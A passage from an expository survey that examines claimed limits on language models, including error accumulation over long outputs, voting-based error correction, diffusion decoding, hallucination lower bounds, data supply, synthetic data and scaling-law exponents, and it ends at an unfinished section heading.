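Majumdar introduces the dependency kernel to explain why drift differs between tasks. The kernel is a table with one entry for each pair of positions in the output, measuring how much knowing one token helps predict the other when the prompt and all remaining tokens are known. Majumdar describes the kernel of code as "banded", because tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, and that of a poem as "dense", because rhyme and tone link distant words. An early mistake in a poem could therefore affect everything that follows.

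Proposition 6 assumes that the extra risk at each step is proportional to these links with earlier mistakes. It proves that $\gamma$ is at least $e^{-c_1L}$ for a banded kernel and at most $2e^{-c_2L}$ for a dense one, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Both bounds shrink exponentially as $L$ grows. Because the extra risk per step cannot exceed 1, $\gamma$ is at least $e^{-L/2}$ for every kernel. The banded bound therefore holds for poems too. The proposition does not prove Majumdar's claim that code is more robust than poetry, though the claim may still be true.

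The paper's measurements also cover only 32 tokens per output in five benchmarks, and they use a simpler measure that ignores the rest of the text. Most links between distant lines, such as a function call and the function's definition, would fall outside those 32 tokens.

By Proposition 7, $\gamma$ does not get smaller when an ideal verifier inspects the text during generation and replaces any faulty beginning with a correct one. This understates the benefit, because a verifier that caught and replaced every wrong token would make the output correct at any length. It is harder to establish whether such a verifier exists. A program can check brackets and data types while a model is still writing code, but whether a line suits a poem may depend on lines not yet written.

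### Error rates on long tasks

LeCun's slide cites a study in which GPT-4 scored 59% on multiplying three-digit numbers and 4% on four-digit ones. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) objects that no constant error rate fits both scores. Multiplying by hand takes 9 single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit ones. A constant rate that gives 59% for 9 products would give about 39% for 16. GPT-4 scored only 4%, so the formula can also overestimate accuracy.

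*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how many simple steps a model can carry out in a row. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first step. By turn 15, however, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

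The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with answers they chose. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so the risk per step grows with the length of the text. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Self-conditioning makes recovery harder, and it was no weaker in larger models. It cannot reduce the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after a mistake.

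Models that produced a chain of thought before each answer did not show this effect, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Sinha and colleagues also use LeCun's premises to make a more optimistic point. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the number of steps that a model completes without error half the time is

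$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

This is about 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$. The formula that LeCun uses against autoregressive models therefore also implies that a gain of 0.9 percentage points in per-step accuracy can make the achievable task ten times longer.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested whether error correction could keep models accurate over a much longer task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

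The researchers gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call received only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so it didn't have to read the long history of earlier moves. It returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs of confusion. It counted each remaining answer as a vote and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

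If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right answer wins by a margin of $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues observed for short answers. Without voting, the chance of a perfect solution is about $10^{-456}$. It rises to 35% with a margin of two votes and to 99.9% with a margin of three. For a fixed margin, the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of moves, but to keep that chance steady, the margin needs to grow only with the logarithm of that number. A margin of five would be enough for a trillion moves.

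The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without error. This is strong evidence against the claim that a fixed error rate makes long tasks impossible for autoregressive models. The underlying model was unchanged and still wrote each answer from left to right.

Voting works only if separate answers to the same question tend not to share the same error. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer, more votes make that answer more likely to win. In a test on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong in both of two separate runs. But in the full solution a few moves proved much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of votes. Independence between answers is different from the independence LeCun assumed, which is between successive tokens within a single text.

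The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs, and a program can easily compare two short answers. The computation required would rise exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each call, because whole sequences of moves would have to match. Many real projects offer no obvious way to divide the work into such small steps. Sinha and colleagues found that combining parallel answers did not reproduce the gains from larger models on their task, so voting is not a general remedy.

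### Does another order of generation help?

LeCun's proposed redesign would separate thinking from writing. In the interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes a network that scores how well an answer fits a prompt. The system would adjust an abstract representation of the answer until the score is as good as possible, and only then turn it into text, possibly with a simple autoregressive model. He says current systems already search for good answers by generating many candidates and picking the best, but he calls this very wasteful. His design would let the system correct an answer before writing any text, but a wrong score would still lead to a wrong answer.

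Diffusion models change the order in which tokens are generated. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) analyses masked diffusion, in which a model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each step. It chooses the tokens within each step independently. Suppose two blanks should contain either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A model that fills in both at once produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. If it fills in one blank first, it can choose the second word to match the first.

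Now suppose a text contains many such pairs and the model fills in the blanks in random order over 100 steps. Each pair has a 1% chance of being filled in during a single step, so it has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. This hardly affects the average quality per token, however long the text is. But the chance that every pair is right is 61% for 100 pairs and 0.7% for 1,000. To keep that chance steady, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the number of pairs.

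Feng and colleagues prove both parts of this pattern. They measure quality per token by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss. For languages in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones, near-optimal perplexity takes the same number of steps regardless of the text's length. If the entire sequence must be valid, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length. They prove this second result using one artificial language with 16 tokens, so it does not show that every language is equally difficult. In experiments, accurate solutions to school mathematics problems also required many steps, while fluent text needed few.

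A step of a diffusion model usually takes more computation than a step of an autoregressive model of the same design, so diffusion loses its speed advantage when every token must be right. Errors also accumulate in diffusion models. Feng and colleagues' guarantee of valid sequences holds only if the model's learning error shrinks in proportion to the length of the text.

In the process they analyse, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in, as in autoregressive generation. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) notes that most recent large diffusion systems use masking. A diffusion model could repair its errors only if it could change tokens it had already chosen.

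### When training never teaches the right step

Some failures on long outputs look like accumulated errors but have another cause. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that LeCun's argument assumes a model that has learned to predict the next token accurately and makes errors only when it generates text. Training can prevent a model from learning to predict accurately. In the usual method, teacher forcing, the model always receives the correct beginning of a text and learns to predict the next token.

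A maze shows how this can fail. Suppose five corridors lead away from the start and just one of them reaches the exit. Only the first step requires working out which one. After the correct first step, every later step follows the corridor, so the model can predict it without planning, and learning to do so doesn't help it choose a corridor. If it never learns to choose, it succeeds 20% of the time, whether the corridor is 10 steps long or 1,000. If errors accumulated, the longer corridor would be much harder.

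Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a minimal planning task that is straightforward to learn, but both a transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed on it because of teacher forcing. They report preliminary evidence that changing the training objective so that the model predicts several tokens in advance can solve the problem.

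## Do limits set by the training data bind every learner?

In the maze example, the training data contained everything the model needed, but teacher forcing kept it from learning the first step. By contrast, no learner, whatever its architecture, can reliably state a fact if its training data, input and tools contain no information about it. Several stronger theorems set a ceiling on reliability or a minimum rate of hallucination, but they rely on extra conditions, some of which real systems can avoid.

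### Processing cannot add information

Suppose an online shop's assistant has to tell customers whether their parcel has arrived. Half of the parcels have, so the right answer $Y$ has an uncertainty, or entropy, of one bit: $H(Y)=1$. The prompt $X$ contains only the customer's name. The mutual information

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

measures how much the prompt reduces the uncertainty. Here $H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty that remains after reading the prompt, is still one bit, so the mutual information is zero.

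By the data processing inequality, no processing of the prompt can improve on this. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's output. The information that prompt and output together give about the right answer can be split in two ways:

$$I(X;Y) + I(\hat{Y};Y \mid X) = I(\hat{Y};Y) + I(X;Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

If the model knows about $Y$ only through the prompt, the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. It follows that

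$$I(\hat{Y};Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Majumdar divides both sides by $H(Y)$ and calls the right-hand side the reliability ceiling:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}.$$

His Theorem 1 states that no model's output can carry a larger share of the information about the right answer. The proof makes no assumption about the model's size or architecture.

$R^*$ is not a limit on accuracy. In the parcel example $R^*$ is 0, but an assistant that always answers yes is right half the time. A high value does not guarantee accuracy either. If the prompt did reveal whether the parcel had arrived, a model that always gave the wrong answer would reach the maximum of 1, because anyone could recover the truth by reversing its answers.

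### What retrieval and tools add

Theorem 2 describes what happens when the model receives additional context $\tilde{C}$, such as a retrieved document. The ceiling rises by

$$\frac{I(\tilde{C};Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Suppose the assistant can consult a tracking system that is right 90% of the time, both when the parcel has arrived and when it hasn't. This leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling rises from 0 to 0.53 and the best possible accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. A perfect tracking system would raise the ceiling to 1 and the accuracy to 100%.

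Majumdar also lists calculators and code interpreters among the tools that raise the ceiling, but the theorem does not imply that they do. The question "What is 17 × 24?" determines its answer, so the ceiling is already 1 without a calculator. A calculator reduces the computation the model has to do, which mutual information does not measure.

In this theory, the gap between $R^*$ and 1 has a resolvable part, which further context can close, and a subjective part, which depends on matters such as a reader's taste. Theorem 2 implies that no additional context can close the subjective part, but only because it assumes that the context reveals nothing more about these matters. A writer can learn more about a reader's taste by asking which of two endings she prefers. The permanent floor for creative writing therefore follows from the theory's definitions.

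Majumdar looks for such ceilings in benchmark results. On most writing benchmarks, the five best models score close together and well below the maximum, whereas on mathematics benchmarks where the top scores are similarly close, they are almost perfect. This fits the theory, but similar training data or inconsistent grading could produce the same pattern.

### Facts stored in the weights

For factual questions, Majumdar counts "missing world knowledge" as part of the context that the model lacks. Whether this produces a ceiling depends on whether the facts are treated as fixed. If people's birthdays are fixed, for example, each question about a birthday determines its answer, so $H(Y \mid X)=0$ and the ceiling is 1. The theorem then sets no limit, even for a model trained on no biographies.

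One can instead treat each birthday as a random draw from 365 days. A name gives no information about the date, so about 8.5 bits of uncertainty remain and the ceiling is 0. But a model that has memorised the birthdays from its training text can exceed this ceiling by answering every question correctly.

The theorem does not cover such a model. Its proof assumes that the model's internal representation depends only on the prompt and perhaps on unrelated randomness. Trained weights violate this assumption because they depend on training text that mentions the birthdays.

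The theorem can be repaired by counting the training data $D$ as a source of information:

$$\frac{I(\hat{Y};Y)}{H(Y)} \le \frac{I(X,D;Y)}{H(Y)}.$$

This version holds for every learner that has only the training data and the prompt. Calculating a number from it requires knowing how much the training data reveals about each answer. For some kinds of facts, one can estimate this by counting how often they occur.

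### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Nobody can infer these from other facts. Suppose a training set contains a million such statements, counting repeats, and 200,000 of them appear exactly once. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next statement from the same source will be new, which here is 200,000 divided by a million, or 20%.

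If a random statement is removed from the training set, it is absent from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. The chance of this is 20%, and the next statement from the source has almost the same chance of being absent from the training set.

A model that predicts such text well must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for statements it has not seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. When the model generates text, almost all of this 20% consists of falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

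$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge M - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $M$ is the share of the $n$ training statements that appear exactly once. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model in the lunch example must hallucinate in at least 19% of its statements about lunches.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies on average. For example, statements that it gives a probability of one in a million must each make up, on average, one millionth of the source's text. A model that only repeats its training statements gives unseen statements a probability of zero, although they make up about 20% of further text. Its miscalibration is therefore about 20% or more, so the bound allows its hallucination rate of zero.

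The bound gives no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or about sums, which follow rules. Kalai and Vempala suggest that other architectures or training methods might prevent these errors. But more text may not help with arbitrary facts, because in many natural collections a constant share of the items appears only once, no matter how large the collection grows.

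Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that hallucination does not depend on calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Suppose there are $|U|$ unseen statements, at most $K$ of them are true, and each is equally likely to be true. Then

$$\text{expected hallucination rate} \ge \text{innovation} \times \left(1-\frac{K}{|U|}\right).$$

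Under these assumptions, nearly everything new that the model generates is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Das and Srivastava conclude that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that generates new content.

The theory depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fails wherever a learner can infer new truths, for example by adding two numbers that nobody has added before. The theory also defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training data can produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination.

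In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried to turn Kalai and Vempala's bound into a formula for the actual hallucination rate. They found that the coefficients varied significantly with model type, model capacity and data, so they use the bound only as a qualitative guide.

### From recognising errors to making them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalise the argument by comparing two tasks, generating valid statements and recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The recognition test consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of randomly chosen errors. The language model serves as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If this classifier is wrong at a rate $c$, the rate at which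 the model generates errors is at least

$$2c - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all accepted statements together and their true probability.

The proof is short. Twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of possible errors it accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects:

1. Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$ in the model. The share of errors accepted is therefore at most the total probability that the model gives to them.
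2. The share of valid text rejected exceeds the probability that the model gives to all rejected statements by at most $\delta$.
3. Some of these rejected statements are errors. The rest are valid, and there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$.

Adding these gives the bound $2c \le \text{error rate} + |V|/|E| + \delta$. The argument does not depend on tokens or layers, so it holds for any architecture.

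Anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise therefore also causes errors in generation. Sometimes the difficulty comes from the data. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the classifier can do little better than guess, and a calibrated model that names a date will almost always be wrong.

In other cases the limit comes from the model. A trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. It therefore makes the same prediction after "out of" in "she is out of her mind" and "he is out of his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it gets the next word wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

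Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its chain of thought and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, a lack of data does not explain V3's errors.

For arbitrary facts, the 2025 paper also improves on the older bound. Each birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so Kalai and Vempala's bound subtracts a term of 300/364, or 0.82. If 20% of the statements appear only once in the training data, their bound is negative and sets no limit. The newer theorem replaces this term with 2/364 but subtracts a larger correction for the size of the training set. With the same 20% and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million.

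The theorem counts training examples rather than distinct facts, unlike the simpler version in the paper's introduction, in which a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once. Suppose a text mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's 100 times each. One fifth of the birthdays appear only once, but they account for 20 of the 8,020 mentions, or 0.25%.

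### Abstention avoids errors but does not supply facts

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been trained to predict text but not trained further. The usual training objective makes these models roughly calibrated. If the calibration error $\delta$ is not zero, the model could lower its loss by raising or lowering the probabilities of all accepted statements together, so a flexible enough model will tend to correct the error during training.

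Later training can change this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". It predicts ordinary text poorly, so it does not meet the theorem's calibration condition.

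They argue that developers' tests discourage such caution. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For $t=0.9$ the deduction is 9 points, and a guess that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of

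$$p - 9(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9. Retrieval does not remove the need for such scoring, because a model under right-or-wrong scoring still gains from guessing when a search finds nothing.

A learner with no information about someone's birthday can avoid a false statement by abstaining, but it still won't know the birthday. If it guesses, its chance of being right is at most 1 in 365, whatever its architecture. This limit binds every learner, whereas the minimum hallucination rates apply only to models that also meet the conditions in the table below. Kalai and Vempala, Kalai and colleagues, and Das and Srivastava all assume error-free training data for simplicity.

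| Result | Conditions on the data or task | Conditions on the model | What avoids the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar, Theorem 1 | The prompt leaves the answer uncertain | It knows about the answer only through the prompt | Facts stored in the weights, retrieval, questions to the user |
| Kalai and Vempala | Independent samples from an unchanging source; unseen facts cannot be inferred; falsehoods far outnumber facts | It is calibrated | Abstaining or repeating only known facts |
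| Das and Srivastava | Unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and few are | It makes statements outside the training data | Repeating only known facts, or inferring new ones where the data allow it |
| Kalai and colleagues | Valid statements are hard to recognise and far fewer than possible errors | It is calibrated at one threshold | Abstaining, or a better model if the data suffice |

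### How many examples do a million facts require?

Mohsin and colleagues try to calculate how much data a model needs to learn arbitrary facts. Their Theorem 4 concerns $m$ independent yes-or-no facts. To keep the error rate at or below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure), it requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to

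$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}.$$

The proof starts from a standard result that about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough, where $d$ measures how many different patterns a class of models can fit. It then wrongly treats this number as necessary, when fewer examples may be enough.

A million facts illustrate the difference. For an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives about $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ examples if one takes the constant of proportionality as 1 and uses the natural logarithm. Now suppose that every example states one fact correctly and that all facts are equally likely to come up. After $n$ random examples, the expected share of facts not yet seen is about $e^{-n/m}$. This falls to 1% at

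$$n = m\ln 100 \approx 4.6 \text{ million}.$$

A learner that memorises these examples knows about 99% of the facts. The formula gives a number more than 36,000 times as large. About 3.9 million examples are enough for an error rate of 1%, because the learner can guess on the 2% of facts it has not memorised and be right about half the time.

The theorem might instead mean that the learner must know every fact. To have a 95% chance of seeing all million facts, the learner needs at most about 17 million random examples, still 10,000 times fewer than the formula gives. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ suits some problems with noisy answers, but there is no mention of noise in Theorem 4.

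The weaker conclusion that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to the number of arbitrary facts still holds, because learning one fact doesn't help with learning another. Rare facts increase the number of examples needed, since popular facts may appear thousands of times in a random sample before an obscure one appears.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that false statements in the training data set a floor on the error rate, even with unlimited data. A base model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text repeats some of these errors. But a learner can compare sources. If each of five mentions of a yes-or-no fact has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. A majority vote does not, however, correct a misconception that most sources share.

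### Do larger data sets contain more spurious correlations?

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017), Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo argue that very large databases must contain arbitrary correlations merely because of their size. They call a correlation spurious if it also appears in randomly generated data, and conclude that most correlations are spurious.

Part of their argument uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies patterns that must appear in any large enough collection. For example, any row of nine zeros and ones contains three evenly spaced digits that are all the same. A row of eight need not, as 00110011 shows. Six such digits are guaranteed only once the row has at least 1,132 digits.

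These theorems are correct, but they concern whether patterns exist somewhere in the data, not whether a learner will mistake them for general rules. The conclusion about most correlations also depends on counting all possible databases equally, and nearly all of these are random strings, unlike human text.

Chance correlations become a greater problem when a data set gains more series of measurements, but a smaller one when each series gains more observations. Among 1,000 unrelated series with 100 observations each, there are roughly 500,000 pairs, and the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.45, which could easily look meaningful. With 10,000 observations per series, it falls to about 0.05. Increasing the number of series to 10,000 instead, still with 100 observations each, gives about 50 million pairs and raises the strongest chance correlation to roughly 0.5.

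A learner can also test a pattern on new data, where a coincidental pattern usually fails to hold. Language models trained on most of their text only once do this continually, because a pattern that fails in later text increases the loss.

Other misleading correlations come from how the data were collected rather than from chance. Suppose the hospital with the sickest patients prints its logo on every X-ray. A model can then predict illness from the logo, and more X-rays from the same hospitals only strengthen the association. Images from other hospitals would expose the error, as would an experiment that removes the logo. Every learner that sees only the original hospitals' X-rays has this problem.

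### How much human text is left?

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the supply of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for differences in quality and for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use the whole supply between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued.

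In 2025 Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or 12% of the central estimate of 300 trillion. If training sets doubled every year from there, they would reach that amount in about three years.

The estimate leaves out private documents, images and video. A shortage of text would matter most for methods that need ever more of it for each improvement. Children learn their first language from far fewer words, under 100 million by age 13 according to a common estimate, though they also see, touch and interact with the world. The supply of text therefore limits current training methods in practice, but this limit does not follow from a theorem about learning.

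### What synthetic data adds

Synthetic data is text that a model generates for further training. By the data processing inequality, it can't contain more information about the outside world than the model that generated it. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model's output won't reveal it.

Repeatedly training models on earlier models' output can lose information. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), training each model on the output of the previous one. If a statement makes up one in 1,000 of a model's outputs, a random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing it. If the next model learns only from a sample without the statement, it may never produce it. Mohsin and colleagues add that this process can also entrench an earlier model's factual errors.

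Model collapse depends on replacing the original data with synthetic data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the human data and added each generation's synthetic data to it. Collapse did not occur in their experiments, and they proved that the error stays bounded for a simple linear model.

Synthetic data can be very useful when a learner already has the necessary information but hasn't done the computation needed to use it. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so by the standard of mutual information, a learner that has the rules has nothing left to learn. But finding good moves takes an enormous amount of calculation. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, learned only from games against itself and then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

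The same approach works for mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning on such problems and on programming tasks had raised a model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. At this stage, the model learned from its own attempts, without human-written solutions. Theorems about unseen arbitrary facts do not apply here, because the correct answers follow from the questions.

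### Learning from experience

By running an experiment, querying a register or asking a user, a system can also learn facts that its training text did not contain. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that data from an agent's own interactions will eventually far exceed human-written data. Bounds based on a fixed collection of text no longer apply to a learner that gathers new data this way, although the data processing inequality still holds for everything it has observed so far.

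A learner that chooses its own observations may also need far fewer of them. Suppose a device fails above a certain voltage, and the threshold could be any of a million settings. A learner can find the exact threshold in 20 tests by testing the middle of the remaining range each time, but it would typically need hundreds of thousands of tests if the settings were chosen at random.

For arbitrary facts, choosing what to observe helps much less, because the learner still has to look up each fact separately. In the example with a million facts, a learner that never looks up the same fact twice needs 990,000 observations to cover 99% of them, compared with 4.6 million if it observes facts at random. Experience does not help with facts that left no record, such as what most people ate for lunch on a particular day a century ago.

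## Do measured scaling laws show a wall, and does the architecture set the slope?

Even if the training data contain everything a learner needs, each further improvement may take more resources than the last. Measured scaling laws show these diminishing returns, but no point at which more resources stop helping. The best-known argument that the resources required are prohibitive includes in the error a part of the loss that no predictor could remove. Architecture has so far affected how good a language model is at a given size much more than how fast it improves with size. The experiments behind this finding used far less compute than the largest training runs.

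### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a transformer's loss follows a power law in whichever resource is scarce. For parameters it has the form

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The formula has no floor, so the loss would approach zero as $N$ grows.

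*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Chinchilla law, which adds the irreducible loss $E$. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to work out how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, and the one that relied on this formula gave a different answer from the other two.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that stopped too early and results that the original paper rounded too coarsely. The reported confidence intervals were narrow enough to require more than 600,000 experiments, but the team had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected exponents are 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, and the new fit agrees with the paper's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla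 Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its practical advice.

The assumed floor has a large effect on the fitted exponent. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.0 bits per token and another, with ten times as many parameters, has a loss of 2.8. Without a floor, these measurements give an exponent of 0.03. With a floor of 2.6 bits, the loss above the floor halves from 0.4 to 0.2, and the exponent is 0.30. Testing a third model with a hundred times as many parameters as the first could show which fit is better, but the predicted losses are 2.61 bits without the floor and 2.70 with it, so the measurements have to be precise. Researchers now often fit the floor and exponent together and then analyse only the loss above the floor, as in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025).

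### What it costs to halve the loss

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) use the 2020 exponents to argue that scaling is unsustainable. They compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Its error has an exponent of 1/2, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, which scientists already consider computationally demanding. For language models, they assume an exponent of 0.1, which they call generous. Reducing the error tenfold then takes $10^{1/0.1}$, or ten billion, times the resources, and halving the loss takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times.

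The table applies the same calculation to the measured exponents. The compute exponent in its last row follows from the other two corrected exponents, if parameters and data grow in the best proportion.

| Law | Resource | Exponent | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, total loss | parameters | 0.075 | about 10,000 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, total loss | data | 0.095 | about 1,500 times |
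| Kaplan and colleagues, total loss | compute | 0.05 | about 1 million times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, part of the loss due to limited size | parameters | 0.348 | about 7 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, part of the loss due to limited data | data | 0.366 | about 7 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all loss above the floor | compute | 0.178 | about 49 times |

Halving all of the reducible loss takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the data, and therefore about 49 times the compute. The million is also a multiple of compute, so it should be compared with 49 rather than with seven, which is a multiple of parameters alone. The difference is still very large.

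Coveney and Succi define a wall as a point beyond which more resources make the result worse. Their example is a computer estimating the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate at first, but eventually rounding errors make it worse. They find no such reversal for language models and, despite their paper's title, do not claim that models have hit a wall. They call the debate about a wall "comparatively marginal" next to the cost.

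### Is the irreducible part an error?

Critics of this argument have objected that it ignores the irreducible loss. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that including it makes no difference to their conclusion. They accept an exponent $\alpha$ of about 1/3 for the loss above the floor and then calculate how steeply the total loss $L$ falls at a given size:

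$$\text{running exponent} = \alpha \cdot \frac{L-E}{L}.$$

The running exponent is 0.1 when 30% of the loss is reducible and 0.05 when 15% is. It shrinks as models grow because the irreducible part makes up a growing share of the loss. Succi and colleagues conclude that the exponent of 1/3 is irrelevant for large models.

The algebra is right, but the running exponent is a poor measure of efficiency because it makes a model look less efficient as its loss approaches the lowest possible value. For example, the best possible loss for a program that predicts fair coin tosses is one bit per toss. A program with a loss of 1.01 bits is almost perfect, yet its running exponent is close to zero, and no amount of computing power will halve its total loss.

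Language models are in a similar position. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit puts the floor at about 2.62 bits per token. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the fit gives a total loss of about 2.85 bits, of which only 8% is reducible. Half of that total is 1.42 bits, well below the floor, so if the fit is right, no increase in resources, whether 1,024-fold or larger, could halve the total loss.

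Succi and colleagues also argue that ignoring the floor means giving up consistency, the requirement that a numerical method's error should vanish as its resources grow. But the reducible loss can meet this requirement. As Majumdar sets out, the total loss is exactly the sum of two parts:

$$L = H(Y \mid X) + \text{KL}.$$

The term $H(Y \mid X)$ is the irreducible loss. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only if they match, so it is the natural counterpart of an error in a simulation. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) defines reducible error in the same way.

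The concern about compute holds in a weaker form. With the corrected exponents, cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes about 400,000 times the compute. That is far less than the factor of $10^{20}$ that Coveney and Succi derive from the compute exponent of 0.05, but it is still out of reach for the largest developers, who would start from runs of around $10^{26}$ operations.

### Do non-Gaussian outputs cause errors to pile up?

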